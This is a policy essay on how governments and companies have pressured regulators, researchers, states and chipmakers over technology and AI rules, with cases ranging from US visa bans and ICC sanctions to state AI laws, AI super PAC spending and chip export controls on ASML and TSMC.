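On 5 December the European Commission fined the platform X about $140 million under the DSA. Rubio called the fine an attack on all American tech platforms and the American people. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. *State Dept. Bars Five Europeans for ‘Extraterritorial Censorship of Americans’* (2025), an article on the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection, reprints most of the announcement. Rubio accused the five of leading efforts "to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints".

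Some accounts describe the targets as five European officials, which is wrong. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary who named them, wrote that none was a current UK or EU official. The only former commissioner was Thierry Breton, who had been responsible for the EU's digital policy until 2024. The other four ran private organisations:

- Imran Ahmed heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research on hate speech and disinformation and presses platforms and advertisers to act on it.
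- Clare Melford heads the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of carrying disinformation.
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon lead HateAid, a German group that helps people who suffer abuse online.

Ballon came closest to holding a public post. Rogers noted that Ballon sat on the council that advises Germany's DSA regulator, and that HateAid is a "trusted flagger", which means platforms must prioritise its reports of illegal content.

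Rogers also stressed that the department was restricting visas, not imposing severe financial sanctions. Europeans on short visits often need only an online travel authorisation, not a visa. Hussein (2025), in *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms to censor American*, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the State Department may have flagged at least some of the five to the agency that runs this system. Ahmed had more to lose because he was a permanent resident living in the United States. Rubio had declared him deportable four days before the announcement, without warning him, and on 25 December a court temporarily blocked his detention.

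The case against Breton rested on a letter he sent to Elon Musk, the owner of X, in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump live on the platform. In it, Breton reminded Musk of X's legal duties and of open proceedings against it. Breton responded to the ban by pointing out that all 27 member states had voted for the DSA, and France's foreign minister said that the law did not apply outside Europe.

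The bans had little to do with AI. Rogers's accusation against Breton concerned the DSA, although he was also the commissioner in charge of the AI Act when the Commission proposed it. Her accusations against the other four concerned disinformation, hate speech and access to platform data. But the policy could reach people who work on AI. In early December, according to press reports, the department told consular officers to examine visa applicants for past work in fact-checking, content moderation, "compliance, and trust and safety". AI companies employ people in these jobs, and a public body that tests AI models might want to hire them.

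### The ruling that suspended the visa policy

Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July 2026 while the researchers' lawsuit continues. The government said the policy covered only people who help foreign governments censor Americans, but it could not connect the researchers and campaigners it had barred to any use of foreign state power. Boasberg found the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it penalised one side of a debate. Foreigners who wanted less content moderation had no comparable reason to worry about the policy. He also cited a press report that the State Department had looked for evidence that EU member states were abusing the DSA to censor online content and found none.

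His reasoning protects researchers more than it protects regulators. He accepted that the United States may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress lawful speech on American soil. He thought the Brazilian revocations, at least, fitted that description. Breton was "at most a closer case", because the department relied on something he did in office but punished him after he had left. A narrower policy that covered only serving officials would therefore stand a better chance in court.

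Whether such a policy could cover AI regulators would depend on the rule they enforce. The US government could describe a fine over a chatbot's output as censorship, much as it does a fine over posts on X, but a fine for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities would be harder to present that way.

### What a financial listing did to the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The dispute over the court is the best-documented case of how financial sanctions affect officials in a wealthy European country who depend on American banks, cards and software, although it is unrelated to AI rules.

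Trump signed the sanctions order on 6 February 2025. *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, gives the stated reason, which was that the ICC had opened inquiries into personnel of the United States and its allies and had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, although neither the United States nor Israel is a member. Washington first listed the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, then judges, deputy prosecutors and others, and by October 2026 it had listed 17 people.

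Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, has said that he lost his accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal, and that Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards. The sanctions had these effects outside the United States because the companies that processed the payments and bookings were American.

The best-known loss of service is disputed. In May 2025 ICC staff told reporters that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Both statements can be true, since Microsoft could have cut off one user without ending its service to the institution. Microsoft also said that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, which leaves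 open who made the decision. At any public body that runs on foreign software, a sanctioned official can lose a work account while the supplier continues to serve everyone else.

On 9 October 2026 the State Department listed the ICC itself. The listing applied at once, as both Steptoe and the National Law Review article explain, but the Treasury simultaneously issued a general licence, which is a standing permission, for dealings that keep the ICC running. That licence expires on 7 April 2027. News' *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reported instead that the sanctions would take effect only after 180 days. The difference matters little to a landlord who wants to collect rent this winter, but any business with the ICC that falls outside the licence is already prohibited.

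Three other licences cover the ICC's pension plan, certain detainees, and some IT-related activities. Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), which carries the State Department's explanation, says the IT licence includes cloud and software services. This licence avoids an immediate shutdown of the ICC's computers, but the Treasury can withdraw it, and it does not oblige any supplier to stay. Working for the ICC does not in itself make someone a listed person, but Americans need a licence or exemption to provide services to the ICC, so the April deadline matters to its American staff.

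The October measure is openly coercive. ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions As Part Of Drive* (2026) quotes Rubio's ultimatum: "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC". He also told allies that rely on American troops that they should rein in the ICC. The department says it can adjust the 180-day licence depending on member states' progress. The licence sets the deadline that compellence needs, but Rubio set out no specific demands.

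The president could not use the same order against an AI regulator, because it covers only ICC-related conduct. He would need another legal basis, such as a new emergency declaration. If the Treasury then listed a European AI regulator, an American developer would need a licence from its own government to pay that regulator a fine. A developer that wanted to keep selling in Europe might therefore lobby against the listing, which gives regulators a protection that the ICC lacks.

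### Demands from Congress

In 2023, a House of Representatives subcommittee subpoenaed records from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation. The subcommittee's chairman, Jim Jordan, regarded the research as censorship. The Observatory lost its funding and leadership and eventually wound down. Boasberg attributes this to the combined effect of the inquiry, broad demands for documents and private lawsuits.

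The subcommittee made similar demands of regulators abroad, but could not easily compel them to comply. Companies hold copies of what regulators send them, however, and in February 2025 Jordan, as chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed large technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about content rules. That November he asked Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety commissioner, to testify. She is also an American citizen, which gives Congress more legal power over her than over most foreign regulators.

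Congress has an ordinary reason to ask how foreign rules affect American speech, and a demand for documents is not in itself a demand to drop a rule. But it can still serve a pressure campaign, because a regulator who knows that a hostile committee may publish her letters has a reason to write fewer or vaguer ones. Democrats will control the House's demands for documents from January 2027, when they take over the chamber and appoint its committee chairs. The administration will still control visa bans and financial listings.

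### Who became more cautious

The clearest evidence of a chilling effect concerns researchers. The plaintiff in the visa case, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, has about 500 members in 47 countries. It told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it had suspended its events in the United States and would spend tens of thousands of dollars to split its annual summit between two countries. Some members refused to put their names to its report on the state of their field. Others asked it to remove them from its website. One member skipped a meeting in Berlin for fear of not being allowed back into the United States.

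These accounts come from people who were asking a judge for help, but the changes they describe are specific, and Boasberg accepted them at this early stage. In a Knight First Amendment Institute statement, the coalition's director, Brandi Geurkink, also says the public will lose independent information about the effects of AI. Her claim is plausible, although the court record is mainly about research on disinformation and content moderation.

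Officials have changed course less visibly. When the State Department listed the ICC, it complained that neither the court nor its members had taken meaningful steps to meet American concerns, which implies that 20 months of sanctions on individuals had not achieved their purpose. Germany and the Netherlands pledged the ICC their full support. The EU kept the DSA, and Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro less than two months after the visa revocations.

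Trump also sanctioned ICC officials in his first term, but the effect of those sanctions is harder to judge. President Biden lifted them in April 2021. That September Khan, then newly in office, cited limited resources and said he would prioritize crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan over other parts of the investigation, which included alleged crimes by American forces. Fear of new sanctions may have contributed, but he made the decision after the earlier ones had been lifted.

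In March 2021, hours after the EU punished four Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, China sanctioned ten Europeans and four institutions, accusing them of spreading lies and harming its sovereignty. The ten included five members of the European Parliament, three national legislators and two researchers. China barred them and their families from its territory and restricted business with organisations linked to them. AI rules played no part in this dispute either. The Parliament responded in May by refusing to consider a major EU investment agreement with China until Beijing lifted the sanctions. Beijing lifted those on the Parliament's members in 2025, when the agreement was still unratified.

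A foreign ban can win a politician support at home, but a researcher who studies China loses part of her livelihood if she can no longer go there. AI specialists similarly depend on the United States, where many of the leading developers, conferences and future employers are. A visa threat is therefore likely to weigh more on a young model tester who hopes to work in California than on the commissioner who signs the fine.

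## Budgets, lawsuits, lobbying and election money

The US federal government can pressure a state by suing it, attaching conditions to its grants or taking away its power to legislate on a subject, but it can't impose tariffs on the state or deny visas to its officials. Companies pressure lawmakers by lobbying them, warning that products may become unavailable or funding campaigns against them. Most of these methods are a normal part of democratic politics, so it is harder to distinguish advocacy from threats here than in disputes between countries.

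### From a failed moratorium to an executive order

American states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, a trade group, wants a single national standard so that companies don't have to follow dozens of rulebooks. Congress could set one through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

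The Constitution gives Congress the power to preempt state laws, but preemption is closer to brute force than to coercion because it leaves the state no decision to make. Supporters of preempting state AI laws have not had enough votes to pass it. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were again promoting similar language by November.

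On 11 December Trump acted without Congress. The executive order he signed, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), could not repeal a state law, but it gave federal agencies several ways to make one costly to keep:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws and to make the states concerned ineligible for part of their federal broadband money.
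- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to grants that they award at their own discretion.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had to look for federal rules that might override state ones.

The grant conditions come closest to coercion. They amounted to deterrence for a state without an objectionable law, which could keep its grants by not passing one. A state that already had such a law faced compellence, but the conditions let it comply by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

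The Supreme Court has its own tests for when a grant condition is unconstitutional. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed drinking under 21, partly because the condition was clear and related to road safety. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That money could exceed a tenth of the state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts compared the threat to a gun to the head.

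Broadband grants are a much smaller share of any state's budget, so their size alone probably doesn't make the condition unlawful. The condition is more vulnerable because Congress did not make the money depend on AI laws, and because the link between broadband and AI laws is weak. Trump seems to have anticipated the second objection, since his order requires the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws endanger the broadband programme.

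### The broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion BEAD broadband programme in 2021. About $21 billion remained after the states had planned their networks, and they hoped to spend part of it on "non-deployment" activities such as workforce training and remote health care. The conditions for that money were due in March 2026. In June officials promised them for the summer (Roth 2026, Broadband Breakfast), but six senators from both parties were still asking for them at the end of September (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). So the department had not yet issued the rule under which a state would lose this money for regulating AI.

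House Democrats described the delay as unlawful withholding. New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million. The delay was a poor way to press states on AI because it applied to all of them. A state that had repealed its AI law in the spring would have waited just as long as one that kept it. The prospect of a future rule may still have made some legislators hesitate.

The broadband programme has put more direct pressure on state net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic and are unrelated to AI. Under a clause called Condition 50, states that take the money may not enforce certain broadband rules against the providers it funds, even outside the areas where those providers build with federal money. Consumer groups urged California to refuse $1.42 billion unless Washington removed the clause (Keith 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from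 BEAD over Net Neutrality*).

California instead accepted the money in November, but disputed the conditions and said it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). If states did the same with a condition on AI laws, the federal government would have to choose between suing them and cancelling grants that rural voters are waiting for.

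### A letter to Utah and lawsuits against two states

In February 2026 the White House intervened against HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah that would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent. The president's staff wrote to the state senate's majority leader that they considered it "an unfixable bill", and it did not pass the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

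The published sentence from the letter gives an opinion about the bill, which is advocacy, and contains no threat. But the recipient presumably knew that two months earlier the president had ordered agencies to look for ways to cut the grants of states with such laws. The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote and plans to introduce the bill again.

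Colorado gave way on a law that Trump had criticised by name in his order. The 2024 law required developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case later that month, arguing that the law unconstitutionally made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

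The lawsuits probably weren't the only cause. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Legislators had also postponed the law until the end of June 2026, so they had to decide that spring what to do with it. Local politicians already had doubts when the pressure came, as with the EU's AI omnibus.

Minnesota's legislature voted almost unanimously to ban AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued three days before the ban took effect on 1 August. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the Justice Department supported the company in a filing that cited Trump's order. The department argued that the law would cover even a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned states against measures that harm national security. Minnesota's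 attorney general asked the court to dismiss the case the next day. The order's exemption for child protection did not prevent the filing, because it limits only the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress.

A lawsuit is an ordinary way to test whether a law is valid. It becomes coercive when the plaintiff relies more on the cost of the case than on the chance of winning. The department's constitutional argument against Colorado was substantial enough for a court to consider, but the state backed down before any judge considered it.

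In October the department folded its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which focuses on criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. The new task force takes over the old one's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*, so the change does not necessarily end the suits against states. In July the FTC proposed a statement that laws like Colorado's yield to federal law where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

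### The laws that states passed anyway

Three large states have adopted laws for the most powerful AI models. California passed its law in September 2025, before Trump's order. New York's governor signed one about a week after the order, and Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models of this size are available to people in these states, which in practice means every major developer.

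The Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, which suggests that the president's threats did not deter Republicans there either. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

The campaign has since moved back to Congress. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that followed in June. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft's three-year freeze on state laws. In September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress not to preempt state laws at all, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

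Seventeen months after the Senate's vote, Congress had become less of a threat to state AI laws. The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. The original version would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed making it a minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. She may proceed without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

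### Pressure on testing institutes

A government testing institute usually has to follow its minister's instructions, whereas a state legislature can pass a law over a president's objections. The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology after Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had set up in 2023 with £100 million.

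A government can weaken such an institute without closing it. A small budget limits the computing power it can buy and the engineers it can hire away from companies that pay far more. If the director's post stays empty, agreements with developers take longer. Narrowing the institute's mandate stops it from studying certain risks, and the public may never learn what it would have found.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its work would centre on voluntary agreements with companies and on security risks such as cyberattacks. His department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gave an institute founded to test models a role in American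 disputes over other countries' rules. Its first director had already left in February. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, because the executive branch had created the institute without a statute.

The British government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and said the institute would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came three days after US Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation of AI. The timing may be a coincidence, since British ministers had their own security reasons for the change and there is no public evidence that the US demanded it.

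Elected governments are entitled to change their agencies' priorities, but it would be coercion for a minister to make an institute's funding, or its director's job, depend on a favourable test result. There is no public evidence that this happened in either country, although staff who have seen one mandate rewritten may become more cautious even if nobody threatens them. Companies can also apply pressure, because both institutes have relied largely on voluntary agreements to examine models before release. A developer that dislikes a published result can restrict the institute's access to its next model.

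### Lobbying and threats to leave

In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, calculated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. The totals come from the companies' own declarations and cover lobbying on all digital rules, so they do not show how much went to lobbying on AI. The money pays for meetings, studies and staff who follow every amendment. This gives companies an advantage over poorer groups, but it does not in itself punish officials who refuse the companies' requests.

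Some AI developers have also lobbied for regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's law before the governor signed it, and OpenAI endorsed the one in Illinois, calling it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Mondaq. Both companies also had commercial reasons, because similar laws in three large states are easier to follow than conflicting ones, and the high threshold exempts most smaller firms. But they accepted burdens too, including the audits in Illinois.

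Companies sometimes warn that regulation will make them leave a market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. His first statement could have been an honest forecast, since nobody yet knew what the final law would require. But his quick retreat suggests that the warning was not credible, because leaving such a large market would have cost OpenAI too much.

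CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a milder prediction in December 2026, when he argued that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This was advocacy, because he named no company or state, and no law that legislators could drop to prevent a withdrawal.

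A threat to withhold a product is more believable when the company loses little by carrying it out. After Canada passed a law in 2023 that made large platforms pay for news, a rule that did not concern AI, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, while Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. It gave such models away, so it lost no direct sales by withholding them. Its main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators over the use of Europeans' posts as training data.

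Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed the whole code. Signing is voluntary and gives companies an easier way to show they comply with the Act, which binds them either way. Refusing to sign is therefore no more coercive than declining any other optional arrangement. It would be more coercive if several companies refused together and offered to sign in return for weaker duties in the Act.

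### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was trying to stop its conversion into a more conventional business. In American civil cases, each side can require outsiders to hand over relevant documents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. It covered his private messages about SB 53, the bill that became California's law on powerful models.

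OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was behind its critics. That explanation would justify questions about money from Musk, but it is a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a state bill that was not at issue in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, one of OpenAI's team leaders, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

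The subpoenas did not explicitly demand that recipients stop campaigning, so they fall short of coercion in the strict sense. They could still hurt small groups. The Midas Project, another recipient, said it could no longer get insurance because of its subpoena. Calvin refused to hand over the documents, and the governor had signed SB 53 before the dispute became public. The greater danger is to the next bill, because a volunteer group may decide not to advise legislators if it expects a large company to ask for the correspondence.

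### Election money

A *super PAC* is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of such committees fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. They followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC of the cryptocurrency industry that had rewarded friendly candidates and punished hostile ones in 2024. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures:

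| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules for AI | Stricter rules for AI |
| Best-known backers | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

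Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan in June. His defeat could not undo the law, which New York had already adopted, but it could keep him from writing a federal one and serve as a warning to other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

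Spending on a candidate who shares the donor's views is ordinary advocacy. Election spending becomes a threat when a group lets sitting lawmakers know that voting for a certain bill will bring an expensive campaign against them. The same test applies to groups critical of AI. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against the California congressman Jimmy Gomez, who lost his seat, and his colleagues could also take that as a warning. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections.

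Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but that count overstates its influence because many of them were running in safe seats. Sledge's analysis of election filings, published five days before the vote, found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the defeat of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in a heavily Republican state. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on her at more than $4.1 million, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports $4.8 million from a closely linked group. Democrats did well across the country that day, so her loss alone is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

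The victory over Bores also damaged the network. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million. Two other politicians who wrote state AI bills, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with help from Public First. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

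Money can still help block a federal law, which is easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Democrats will have 56. A few senators who fear an expensive primary could therefore stop strict national rules. The 60-vote requirement also hinders the preemption the industry wants, so a deadlock in Congress would leave the laws of California, New York and Illinois in force.

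## Pressure on chipmakers and their suppliers by foreign governments

A government can't give orders to a factory in another country, but it may control supplies or customers the factory needs. It can refuse to license components, withhold raw materials, put a tariff on the factory's products, or forbid its own companies to buy them. It can also open an antitrust case against the firm. The firm then has a commercial reason to change its conduct or to ask its own government to give way.

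Even a small American component can be enough to bring a foreign company's work under US export controls. In April 2024 Peter Wennink, the departing chief executive of the Dutch toolmaker ASML, said that his company could still service restricted machines in certain Chinese factories, "but not with US content", according to Asia Financial's *ASML Will Not Service Some China Equipment, Outgoing CEO Hints*. ASML had built the machines in the Netherlands, but some of the spare parts came from the United States and needed an American licence. The US *foreign direct product rule* reaches further, because it can apply to foreign goods that contain no American parts but were made with American technology.

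### One chip from design to delivery

An AI processor that Nvidia designs for a Chinese customer passes through several countries, and at each step at least one government can stop it.

| Step | Where it mostly happens | Who can stop it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | The United States, by restricting design software |
| Raw materials | China | China, by refusing export licences |
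| Chipmaking tools | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Each of the three, by refusing licences; the United States also through American parts in foreign machines |
| Fabrication | Taiwan | Taiwan; the United States, through the American technology in the factory |
| Memory | South Korea | South Korea; the United States, through the tools |
| Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory | Taiwan, South Korea, South-East Asia | The host country; the United States, through rules on which packaging firms may handle advanced chips |
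| Delivery | China | The United States, by refusing a licence; China, by stopping the chip at customs or telling companies not to buy it |

The United States can therefore intervene at almost every stage of the chip supply chain except the refining of materials. China's power lies at the two ends of the chain. It also packages many simpler chips, a role that became important in the Nexperia dispute.

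In November 2026, the US government sharply narrowed a fast track that let approved packaging firms handle chips for designers in third countries, because Chinese companies could use shell companies there to order advanced chips. 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the change may hurt Samsung's contract chipmaking business and South Korean packaging firms, although it is aimed at China.

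### The Netherlands and ASML

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to China at the last minute. Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, buying more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They can make advanced chips on these machines, including Huawei's Ascend AI processors, by exposing each wafer several times, though at a higher cost and with a lower yield. The Netherlands restricted some DUV models in 2023, again in line with American wishes.

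Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking countries 150 days to adopt American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the United States could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would have to stop delivering DUV machines to China and stop repairing and updating the 300 or more already there.

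The servicing ban would hurt Chinese factories sooner than the sales ban. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), but a factory's yields would suffer within 12 to 18 months without maintenance.

American supporters of the bill cite security. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, agrees that sensitive technology should not go where it could harm Dutch security, but says his country must decide this voluntarily. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* reports that, after lobbying in Washington on 23 June, he objected to "coercion across borders and across the Atlantic".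 In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill and said it preferred to judge exports case by case.

The MATCH Act has the demand, penalty and deadline needed to compel a government, but it gives the Dutch little reason to comply. ASML would lose its Chinese business whether The Hague or Washington imposed the ban. If The Hague refuses, it would lose control over the licences, but it could tell Beijing that Washington imposed the ban. The bill may be more useful to Washington as a bargaining threat than as a law. In August CNews, a Russian technology site, relayed Dutch reports that American officials were using the bill to seek a nearly complete ban on sales and servicing.

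ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. The United States would mainly lose future influence, because a ban would give Chinese factories another reason to buy Chinese machines. CNews cites plans for a state company to make five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, still far too few to meet demand. Beijing might also restrict raw materials in response. Critics ask why ASML should lose its Chinese customers when Washington lets Nvidia sell advanced chips there in return for a share of the revenue.

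### Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China, in factories that need American tools. Until the end of 2025 both companies, like TSMC, had a standing waiver that let them import these tools without seeking approval each time. Washington ended the waivers and gave the two Korean companies licences for 2026 only, according to Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China*. The factories kept running, but the companies now have to apply every year, and each application gives Washington a chance to ask for something in return.

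In November 2026 it emerged that American officials were holding up tools that SK Hynix wanted to expand its Dalian plant. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reports that the company argued more production there would help pay for new memory plants in New York. Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026) values the New York project at US$45 billion and notes that the company faces a year-end deadline for a tax incentive.

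Washington wants to keep advanced production out of China for security reasons. It has made no public demand that SK Hynix could meet to get its tools, so the delay looks more like denial than coercion. SK Hynix has leverage of its own, because American officials may lose the factory they want if they refuse the tools. AI data centres have also increased demand for the older types of memory that the Korean firms make in China, so less production there could raise costs for American buyers.

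### Taiwan and TSMC

The US government has demanded that Taiwan's chip industry invest in the United States and move a large part of its production there. Trump threatened Taiwanese goods with a 32% tariff in April 2025 and later set the rate at 20%. On 15 January 2026, the two sides agreed on 15% in exchange for $250 billion of Taiwanese investment, according to the Associated Press' *US and Taiwan sign $250B trade deal, cutting tariffs on Taiwanese goods* (2026). Taiwan would also guarantee another $250 billion in credit.

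Chips were exempt from those general tariffs. The threat against them rests on Section 232, the national security law that the Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs did not affect. A 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips took effect on the day of the deal, and a broader tariff may follow, as Okun (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that companies that did not build in the United States would probably face a 100% tariff. He wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, according to Hunnicutt in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal*.

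A quota system sets exactly how much tariff relief companies will get, which is a much clearer assurance than the vague promises in the EU's trade deal. While a company is building an American factory, it may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity from Taiwan duty-free. Once the factory is running, the company may import 1.5 times what the factory produces. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* quotes an analyst's estimate that TSMC could export everything it makes in Taiwan duty-free once 40% of its capacity is in America. At that point, the allowance would be 1.5 times 40%, which equals the 60% of capacity remaining in Taiwan.

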